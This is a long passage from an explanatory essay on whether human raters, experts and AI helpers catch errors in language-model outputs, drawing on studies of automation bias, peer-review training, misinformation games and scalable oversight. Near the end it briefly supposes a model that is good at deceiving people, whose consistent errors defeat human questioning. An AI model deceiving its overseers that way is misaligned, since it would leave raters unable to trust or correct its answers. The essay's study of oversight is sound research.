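The article that Brewminate republished describes another experiment in which researchers knew in advance which facts each person knew. People later picked up false information from stories equally often whether or not it contradicted a fact they already knew. Cantor and Marsh's experts, by contrast, were less likely to repeat errors from their own field. If the difference is real, working with a fact regularly protects people more than merely having learnt it, though the experiments also used different materials.

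Age provides another test, because older people have had longer to accumulate knowledge. In a 2014 paper by Umanath, Dolan and Marsh (listed in the Umanath Memory & Aging Laboratory's *Publications*), older adults fell for the Moses illusion more often than younger ones. Yet the older adults knew more of the facts, correctly answering 84% of direct questions about material the experiment had not yet shown them, compared with 74% for the younger adults.

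Older adults were more likely than younger adults to give the right answer when later asked directly, and falling for the illusion did not affect their later memory. An experienced reviewer may therefore approve a false claim and still remember the truth, but this does not protect the person who receives the report.

The study shows that people can know more and still miss more errors. It does not show that the extra knowledge makes them worse at catching errors, because age also affects attention and the speed of retrieval. The older participants may have needed longer to bring the right name to mind, which would fit the idea that quick access to knowledge matters, but other effects of ageing could also explain the result.

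Older adults' knowledge seems to protect them more against repeated false statements than against the Moses question. In *Competing Cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) had people judge statements that contradicted facts in memory, and found that older adults relied on what they knew even when repetition had made a statement easy to process. The difference may arise because judging whether a statement is true requires people to check it against memory, whereas people answering the Moses question are looking for a number.

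### How quickly the right fact comes to mind

Research on chess suggests that much of expertise is fast recognition. In another chapter of the same volume, Hambrick and colleagues describe how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters saw at once what mattered in a position, while weaker players found it with difficulty or not at all. Stronger players did not look more moves ahead than weaker ones.

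Chase and Simon (1973) tested chess players' memory for positions. Stronger players remembered more when the pieces stood as they might in a real game, but skill made almost no difference when the pieces were placed at random. The study had only three players (a master, an intermediate player and a beginner), but the result suggests that expert memory depends on familiar patterns.

A plausible false output is closer to the real game than to the random board, because nearly everything in it is where an expert would expect it. Fast recognition could therefore help an expert catch an error or lead them to overlook it. A neurologist might notice immediately that "basilar" does not belong beside "ganglia", or might recognise the topic so quickly that they miss the wrong word. Cantor and Marsh's experts did better in their own field, which suggests that fast recognition usually helps more than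 it hurts, but it could also explain some of the one-third of errors that they missed.

Researchers can make a fact easier to recall without turning anyone into an expert. Reder and Kusbit had people study the true facts beforehand, and Kamas and colleagues first asked people about the particular name. Both methods helped only a little, and people still missed many of the errors. A fact that a novice read a few minutes ago should be about as easy for them to recall as it can be, so quick recall alone probably would not remove the illusion.

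How people refresh their memory of a fact may also matter. Mullet, Umanath and Marsh (2014) found that recently studying facts protected people against picking up errors, but recently retrieving them did not. This is surprising if accessibility protects people, because recalling something usually strengthens memory for it more than rereading does. It also raises doubt about whether expertise protects experts, who spend much of their working day retrieving what they know.

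Some falsehoods don't contradict anything an expert knows. Marsh and colleagues describe an experiment in which baseball experts and other people learnt invented details about real players, such as that Sammy Sosa likes to read John Steinbeck. The experts remembered these details better because they could connect them to more existing knowledge. Similarly, when an AI answer cites an invented trial of a familiar drug, a doctor knows nothing that contradicts it and may remember it better than a layperson would.

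### Doctors given faulty AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They awarded points for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

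| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the drop in scores on the three with errors. If doctors in the second group scored 90.5% for their first choice on the three cases with sound advice, as the first group did, their overall average of 76.1% means they scored about 62% on the other three, a drop of 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who did consult it was about 41 points.

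The protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the number in the results. The absence of these six participants cannot explain the gap, because even if all of them had received flawed advice and scored 100%, the flawed-advice group's first-choice average would have been only about 81%.

But the trial doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did, because every doctor had access to some advice. On the three flawed cases, doctors with unchanged advice could use the model's correct diagnoses, while the others lost that help and also faced a misleading suggestion. If doctors working alone would have scored 62% on these cases, the whole drop came from losing the correct advice; if they would have scored 90%, the errors caused all of it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment included a group without a chatbot, and found that harm from wrong answers made up about a third of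 the gap between the accurate and faulty versions. The trial's conclusion that the errors induced automation bias is plausible, but supporting it would require a group of doctors working without advice.

Another study made that comparison by testing 223 healthcare professionals on simulated diagnoses, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline, so some of them must have given up diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That is impossible if the professionals were right more than 10% of the time at baseline, so the figure probably refers to odds. A tenfold increase in odds would raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%, for example.

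### What experience adds

A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows more directly what experience adds. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

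The published accuracies give the share of correct suggestions that each group of radiologists rejected, because anyone who chose the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected it. For wrong suggestions, the accuracies give only a minimum share. Radiologists who chose the right category must have rejected the suggestion, but others may have replaced it with another wrong category.

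| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category after a correct suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Right category after a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 20.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected, at least | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| d′, at least | about 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy over the last 40 images | 62% | 64% | 71% |

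The very experienced radiologists rejected far more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the correct ones. Experience therefore made them better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, whereas a general distrust of machines would have made them reject more of both. Some of the apparent gain may be an artefact, because inexperienced readers who rejected a wrong suggestion may more often have replaced it with another wrong category. The groups also averaged only nine people, so the five-point difference between the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers means little.

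The last row of the table is less encouraging. It assumes that the accuracies in the first two rows apply to the last 40 images. The suggestions were right for 28 of these, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The most experienced radiologists did about as well, and the others did worse because they often rejected correct suggestions and seldom corrected wrong ones. An employer who relied on these radiologists to check the system's output would have gained almost nothing in overall accuracy, though correcting a few wrong suggestions about cancers could still matter more than the effect on average accuracy.

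Following the suggestions may have been rational. After seeing the system get ten out of ten cases right, a radiologist who has no other information and initially considered every possible accuracy equally likely should expect the next suggestion to be right with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. A radiologist who is 80% sure of a different category should then defer to the system, while one who is 97% sure should overrule it. Expertise can protect against wrong suggestions by making radiologists justifiably sure more often, but they need to be more certain before objecting to a system with a good early record.

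The radiologists could not know that accuracy would fall to 70%. The accuracy of real systems can also fall, for instance when a hospital uses one on a type of patient that its developers did not test it on. Experts who judge a system by its past performance may keep deferring to it after it has worsened.

The reliance that exposes experts to wrong advice also lets them benefit from correct advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) gave doctors lists of possible diagnoses from language models. The lists significantly helped less experienced doctors, but specialists in blood diseases did not improve, perhaps because they already had the right diagnosis in mind or gave the lists little weight. Biased lists greatly reduced the gains, and having the model reason for longer did not fix this. These smaller gains do not show that the lists made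 doctors worse than they would have been alone.

The review of medical education reports that junior trainees and people outside a speciality agree more often with wrong AI outputs, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The two findings may be connected, because checking the same output takes a specialist less work. If so, specialists seem more independent partly because checking is easier for them, and that part of the difference would disappear on claims that even specialists find hard to check.

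Most of this evidence concerns an AI system's conclusions, not the prose around them. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a suggested category, while a doctor who consults ChatGPT also reads an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that fluent, confident language might make automation bias worse, but that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) says that research on doctors using language models has mostly neglected the explanations' influence. A detailed explanation offers more claims to check, so a specialist may find more errors in it than a novice would, but it could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive to both.

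### Habits of checking

Comparing senior doctors with junior ones cannot show whether checking habits matter, because senior doctors also know more and recall it faster. A better method is to change how people check without changing what they know. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that does this. Its 72 doctors, all trained in AI, evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but here every doctor faced the errors, and the trial randomly assigned some doctors to also receive a nudge meant to make them match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

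Random assignment should leave the two groups with similar medical knowledge. If the nudge improves diagnoses on the flawed cases, the doctors must have had knowledge they were not using. If it makes no difference, they may have lacked the knowledge, or the nudge may not have changed how they checked. Their results on the sound cases also matter, because a nudge that made doctors reject good advice more often would only have shifted their criterion for accepting advice.

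The trial in Pakistan is weak evidence against relying on general habits of caution. Its doctors had recently taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and the errors still lowered their scores. But all of them had taken the course, so the errors might have lowered the scores of doctors without it even more.

Experts also err when no machine is advising them. The radiology paper cites an estimate that over half a million people in the United States die or suffer permanent disability each year because of diagnostic errors. The figure counts harm from errors with many causes, including missing test results, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors overlook a false sentence. In Cantor and Marsh's experiment, which comes closer to measuring this, experts missed about a third of the errors without any AI system to trust, so removing automation bias would still leave a substantial share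 of errors undetected.

### One expert or several raters

An employer might be able to replace an expensive expert with several cheaper raters. Suppose an expert misses 33% of false claims and a non-expert misses 50%. If two non-experts miss claims independently, and the employer rejects any claim that either of them rejects, the pair misses only 25% of false claims. That is fewer than the expert misses, but the pair would also reject more true claims. If each non-expert rejects 5% of true claims, the pair rejects nearly 10%.

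The calculation fails when both raters lack the same knowledge. Two historians who never learnt a fact in cell biology will both miss a false claim about it, and a third historian will not help. Extra raters help most with lapses that vary from person to person, such as those caused by tiredness, while expertise helps most with claims that contradict something only specialists know.

A second expert has the same limitation, although less severely. Let m be the share of false claims that each of two experts misses, and A the share of false claims on which they give the same verdict. The share that both miss is

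m − (1 − A)/2

because the claims on which they disagree divide equally between those that only the first expert misses and those that only the second does. If each misses a third, the results are as follows:

| Agreement on false claims | False claims that both experts miss |
|---|---|
| 56% (independent misses) | 11% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 100% | 33% |

A second expert adds less to a check when experts agree closely, even though high agreement is often taken as a sign of good judgement. Experts with the same training probably miss some of the same errors, since a wrong term that is close in meaning to the right one will tend to fool all of them. An employer could choose experts with different backgrounds, such as a neurologist and a radiologist for a report on a brain scan, so that they are less likely to overlook the same thing.

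When errors are rare, the overall agreement rate between two experts barely shows whether they miss the same ones. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that each expert accepts every true claim and misses a third of the false ones. If their misses are independent, they agree on about 98% of all claims, and 11% of the false claims get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, they agree on 100% of all claims, and 33% of the false ones get past both. To detect the difference, an employer has to measure agreement separately on claims already known to be false.

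## Does training raters help?

Experts are expensive, so an employer might prefer to train the raters it already has. Training could mean rules for marking errors, practice on outputs whose errors the trainer knows, lessons on how AI systems go wrong, or a general course in spotting misinformation. Practice with feedback could teach raters to tell false claims from true ones, but lessons on AI errors may work more like a long warning and mostly make raters suspicious.

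### Journal reviewers and planted errors

The closest controlled evidence on checking expert text comes from medical publishing. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They disguised the origin of three published reports of clinical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then had a full day's training in appraising such trials, a second received a similar package to work through at home, and a third received nothing. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

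| | No training | Training day | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, of 9 | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Major errors found in the third paper, of 9 | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more error than untrained ones in the second paper, but still missed about two thirds of the errors. In the third paper, their advantage shrank to between a half and two thirds of an error. It was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' results on the first paper and for the number of comparisons, and they concluded that the benefit had not lasted.

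That may be slightly too pessimistic. Cochrane's 2023 review of such trials, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7 (confidence interval for the difference 0.20 to 0.90). These figures match the third paper's if the two trained groups are pooled, so a small gain probably lasted, although Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers found more errors than before, not because the trained ones found fewer. The third paper's errors may have been easier to find, or the untrained reviewers may have learnt from practice.

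Every test paper deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more of the papers that were sound. The errors reviewers named are better evidence of whether training helped than their recommendations are, because being more distrustful in general doesn't help a reviewer identify a specific flaw. But a reviewer who lists more complaints of every kind will also name more of the planted errors, and the trial's reported results don't include the number of mistaken complaints.

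Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, so the counts may understate what they could have found. This can't explain why reviewers who didn't reject a paper missed errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, report that reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

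A rater checking an AI answer with one false claim has only one error to catch, while reviewers of these papers had nine. At the average rates for the second paper, training would cut misses from 76% to about 66%. The planted errors were methodological flaws that reviewers had to reason about, so the rates themselves don't apply to an error like a misnamed brain structure.

About four in five reviewers in each trained group thought their reviews would improve, but the training helped less than they expected. An employer who asks raters whether a course was useful will therefore learn little about whether it worked.

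Longer training might help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that links extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, but people who choose such training may already differ from other reviewers. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned some new reviewers a senior colleague as a mentor for their first three reviews. They measured the quality of later reviews, not the number of errors caught. Cochrane, which counts mentoring as training, found that training had little or no effect on rated review quality across five trials.

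### Rating schemes

A rating scheme specifies what raters should look for and how they should record it. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for judging translations, raters mark each faulty passage, choose a type of error such as mistranslation or omission, and grade its severity. In some schemes for judging summaries, the text is split into separate claims, and raters check each one against the source.

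Such schemes are likely to improve accuracy. A rater who must judge every claim can't approve a whole page just because it reads well, and one who would have let a small error pass now has somewhere to report it. But the schemes don't give raters knowledge they lack.

Researchers often judge a scheme by how closely raters agree when they use it, because measuring agreement doesn't require an answer key. But agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose 100 claims are false, half because of a wrong number and half because of an invented reference. Without a scheme, two raters each catch half of both kinds, independently. They agree on 50 claims, and both miss 25. They then adopt a scheme with a category for wrong numbers but none for invented references, and both now catch every wrong number and miss every invented reference. They agree on all 100 claims, but each still misses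 50, and the number they both miss has doubled to 50.

Controlled trials of this kind of instruction have not been encouraging. In two trials reported by Cochrane, journals emailed reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items that the papers reported adequately rose by two percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. Two other trials tested a video course and individual feedback on scoring for grant reviewers, and neither clearly raised agreement. Those trials had 75 and 41 reviewers, so they could easily have missed a worthwhile effect.

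### Courses in spotting misinformation

Two browser games, Bad News and Go Viral!, teach people to recognise fake news by having them produce it. Players of Bad News spend about 15 minutes building a following with techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The designers compare this to a vaccine because they expect a weak dose of manipulation to help people resist the real thing. Early studies found that players trusted false headlines less after the game.

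In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these papers to find out whether players had become better at telling true news from false or only more suspicious. Like Steyvers and colleagues, they measured discrimination by how often people rated a random true item above a random false one (guessing scores 0.5). Their measure of bias runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to +1, for someone who calls everything false. The table gives some of their results.

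| Group | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 online players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Its comparison group, 102 people | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Its comparison group, 60 people | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
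| Its comparison group, 235 people | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that when the true and false items were comparable, the games mainly made people rate all news as less true. The items in the largest sample were not comparable, because the researchers had made up the false headlines but took the true ones from widely covered events. Many players would have known about those events, so added suspicion could hardly make the true headlines seem less true. The Go Viral! players improved significantly, but so did their comparison group, by nearly as much.

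Training may still have a small real benefit. Discrimination rose by about 0.02 on average across all eight groups of players in the reanalysis and hardly changed across the five comparison groups. A gain of 0.02 means ranking about two more pairs of headlines correctly out of 100, which a study of 58 people would almost certainly miss. Bias rose by about 0.15 among players and 0.04 in the comparison groups.

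The other side has since published a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis. Pooling so many people could well reveal a gain that most of the individual studies were too small to detect. The claim that suspicion did not rise is harder to reconcile with the table, though the videos may explain part of the difference. Neither side is neutral, since Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this analysis and the original studies of Bad News, and the critics have defended their position in later work.

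New experiments mostly favour the critics. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications that used more true tweets than the original study. The game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) followed up a study of 1,002 people in India that had found a clear improvement. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after.

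Even a course that worked on fake news might do little for raters. The games teach people to notice signs of manipulation such as outrage, fake experts and conspiracy theories, and a report that mentions the "basilar ganglia" contains none of these. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that such signs are unreliable in news too, since reputable newspapers also publish polarising coverage. They add that Bad News gives players little practice in recognising what is true, which they would need to get better at telling true from false.

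### Practice with feedback

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether playing the game Bad News and then getting feedback works better than the game alone. In their first experiment, 191 people rated some posts, played the game and then rated 12 new posts. After each new rating, a random half were told whether the post was real and which trick, if any, it used. A week later, everyone rated the original posts again. People who had received feedback lowered their ratings of false posts by 0.56 standard deviations more than those who had only played the game, and they also rated real news as more reliable.

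Greater suspicion alone would have lowered the ratings of both true and false posts. But people received praise only for ratings near the ends of the seven-point scale, which could have produced the same pattern. Suppose someone gives a 5 to posts that seem true and a 3 to posts that seem false, and is right 70% of the time. True posts then average 4.4 and false ones 3.6. If the same person learns to give 6 and 2 instead, the averages become 4.8 and 3.2. The gap has doubled, although the person is still right 70% of the time. Higham warns that researchers who compare average ratings can mistake a change in how people use the scale for better discernment.

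The second experiment, with 312 people in the UK, partly answers this objection. One group learnt only whether each rating was on the correct side of the midpoint, and a week later it still rated false posts lower and real ones higher than the group without feedback. People who also had to name the trick in each post did worse, and their ratings of false posts did not clearly fall further than those of the group without feedback. Naming the trick resembles choosing an error type in a rating scheme, so this is a small reason not to assume that finer categories help.

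The gains were much smaller in the live version of Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues reported that players who received feedback improved their discrimination by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in three experiments, none of which assigned feedback at random.

Practice alone has also failed to help. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had some people judge many true and fake news items and told them the answers, with or without game elements. Others played Bad News or had no training. In the final test of the 282 participants, no group was significantly better than the others at telling true headlines from fake ones. But Seabrooke and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment of their own in which the same kind of practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

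The difference may be because generated images share visible flaws, so a person can learn from one image what to look for in the next. False claims have less in common. For example, knowing that the leopard is not the fastest land animal doesn't help anyone judge a claim about the brain. If so, practice should help raters most with errors that recur in a recognisable form, such as invented references or figures that don't add up, and least with isolated wrong facts.

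### Lessons about AI mistakes

Many courses now teach people about the limits of AI, but few researchers have measured whether participants catch more errors afterwards. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that the evidence for such training for teachers comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They trained 87 university educators, partly in evaluating AI outputs, then analysed more than 17,000 messages from the chatbots the educators built. Researchers can use such records to see what people do after a course, but they need a comparison with untrained people to tell what the course changed.

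*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people act out the training of a language model, and it included a comparison group. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for the 133 people in the comparison group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. Neither result shows that people can tell which answers are wrong, since lower trust could lead them to reject more true answers as easily as more false ones.

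According to its subtitle, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both findings can be right, since a student may learn to ask better questions and still believe wrong answers. The doctors in Pakistan whose diagnoses suffered from faulty AI advice had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

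The evidence on whether training helps people catch a language model's errors is thin. A convincing trial would assign raters to training at random, test them on both true and false outputs, and test them again weeks later. It would not need to be very large. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of false outputs that raters accept takes about 385 independent judgements of false outputs in each group, or 39 raters judging ten each. Judgements by the same rater are not fully independent, so a real trial would need more.

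### When nobody knows the right answer

Employers often don't know which outputs are false, which makes it hard to give raters feedback, just as it makes it hard to pay them for accuracy. A trainer can avoid this problem by starting with correct answers and adding errors to them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) did this automatically in a course where students configured chatbots. A second model graded each student's configuration, and if the grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became materially wrong. Students could not switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

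The same method could supply practice material for raters at little cost, but the errors would have to appear regardless of what the rater does. In the course, the errors stopped once a student's configuration no longer received low grades, so students might conclude that careful instructions prevent hallucination. But real models also give false answers to well-written prompts.

Employers could instead collect real errors, such as the "basilar ganglia". Models at least made these mistakes without being asked to. But employers can only collect errors that somebody eventually noticed, so practice on them would leave out the ones that are hardest to see.

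Raters get some feedback from ordinary work, but it can be lopsided. Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs, 20 of which are false, and rejects 10 false ones and 8 true ones. If a supervisor rechecks only the rejected outputs, the rater learns that 8 of 18 rejections were mistaken but not that 10 false outputs were accepted. That feedback gives the rater reason to reject less, even though the rater already accepts half of the false outputs. Rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs would reveal some of the missed errors. In this example, a sample of 16 would contain about two false outputs.

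The supervisor can also be wrong. If supervisors usually overlook a certain kind of error, they will tell a rater who flags it that the output was fine, and over time the rater will learn to overlook it too.

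## Does looking things up, or help from another AI, catch what reading misses?

Raters and supervisors who don't know a fact can look it up or ask another AI model. Either could supply knowledge that pay, practice and closer reading can't. But a search can turn up pages that seem to support a false answer, and the second model may be wrong about the same things as the model it is checking.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

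In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 UK-based freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and moved the slider again. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

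About half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4, a list of six things to look into when checking its answer, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. People with the guidance were right on 73% of questions and people without it on 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have been right on 75%.

A score of 74% is about 35.5 correct answers, 0.5 fewer than GPT-4 got. So on average, people must have rejected about as many true answers as false ones. If they caught 3 of the 12 false answers, for instance, they also rejected 3.5 of the 36 true ones. Their false-acceptance rate would then be 75%, their false-rejection rate about 10% and their d′ about 0.6. Such a rater can somewhat distinguish true answers from false ones, but not well enough to improve on a model that is right three times out of four.

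The guidance may have done some harm. People who had the guidance moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without it when the answer was right, and just as far when it was wrong. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they thought only 55% would help.

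Recchia and colleagues ran the study in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, the guidance group did significantly worse (72% accuracy against 74%). In the second, with 39 people, the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The gap disappeared, but accuracy was still only 74% to 75%.

### Why finding nothing made people more confident

After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing against it. One participant, who wrongly sided with GPT-4 on a question about hearsay, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another couldn't follow the legal material and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because they thought AI is usually right.

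Someone who researches an answer and finds nothing wrong has good reason to be somewhat more confident in it. Suppose they start out 75% sure, and their research would expose a false answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a true one. Finding nothing wrong should raise their confidence to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. If their research would expose 90% of false answers, their confidence should rise to 97%. A layperson who has spent 20 minutes reading about surgery can't easily tell which of these rates is closer to their own, and may treat a weak search as a strong one.

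But if a person correctly judges how reliable their research is, their average confidence in false answers should never rise, even if the research is weak. In the first case, the person would expose 30 of 100 false answers and lose nearly all confidence in them. Their confidence in the other 70 would rise to 81%, so their average confidence across all 100 would fall from 75% to about 57%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. That fits the results, but people may also have searched fairly and overestimated what a short search could reveal. Because only 12 answers were false, misleading web pages on a few questions could also have raised the average.

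The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers and 6 for those who also had guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

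Deference would explain why scores in the main study were so close together, since everyone who copies GPT-4 on the same 48 questions gets the same score, 75%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. But a group of ten is too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

The study used a GPT-4 version from June 2023, and a current model would probably get more of these questions right. People who defer to it would then score higher without being better at catching errors. If a model were right 95% of the time, a rater with the illustrative error rates above would lower accuracy to about 87% by rejecting true answers. Real raters might reject fewer answers from a model they knew to be that reliable. The remaining false answers could also be harder to refute, particularly if the model had searched the web and linked to pages that seem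 to support them.

### Questioning the model

Raters can also question the model about its answer. Whether this helps them judge the answer's accuracy is an open problem, according to UK AISI. In a preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions from the same fields with GPT-3.5. They had no web access and typically spent about seven minutes on each question. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so copying those answers would have scored 75%.

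People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both options scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

Both error rates can be calculated from the counts in the longer version of the paper. The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 people, and 72 of them still answered correctly. Overall accuracy was 71%. People therefore sided with about 62% of the model's false answers and rejected about 18% of its true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

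Even these figures overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat, so people had no error left to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Questioning the model therefore worked in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose errors are consistent with one another, or on one that is good at deceiving people.

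Reading arguments for both options made people more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. This is the preliminary study's most encouraging result, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the improvement was too small to raise overall accuracy significantly.

Bowman and colleagues had reported better results in 2022. People who could chat with a model did better than people alone or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for one of the two tasks, a set of exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they asked the model nothing. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger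 model gave similar results.

This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, gets 95% of those right, and copies the model on the others. If the model is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, the pair scores 77.5%, which is 0.3 × (95% − 70%) = 7.5 points more than the model alone. The gain disappears if the model is also right 95% of the time. In both cases, the person accepts every false answer the model gives to a question they don't know.

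The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer chats and more wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning the model helped. The explanation also doesn't fit the second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories they hadn't read. They couldn't have known those answers beforehand, and the number of messages made no clear difference.

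### Search results without a verdict

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried giving raters an AI fact-checker. In her talk *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), Sophie Bridgers described testing raters who were worse at checking facts than the AI, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. The researchers wanted the AI's help to bring the raters up to the experts' level. Bridgers warned that a higher average could hide cases where a wrong AI verdict made raters do worse than they would have alone.

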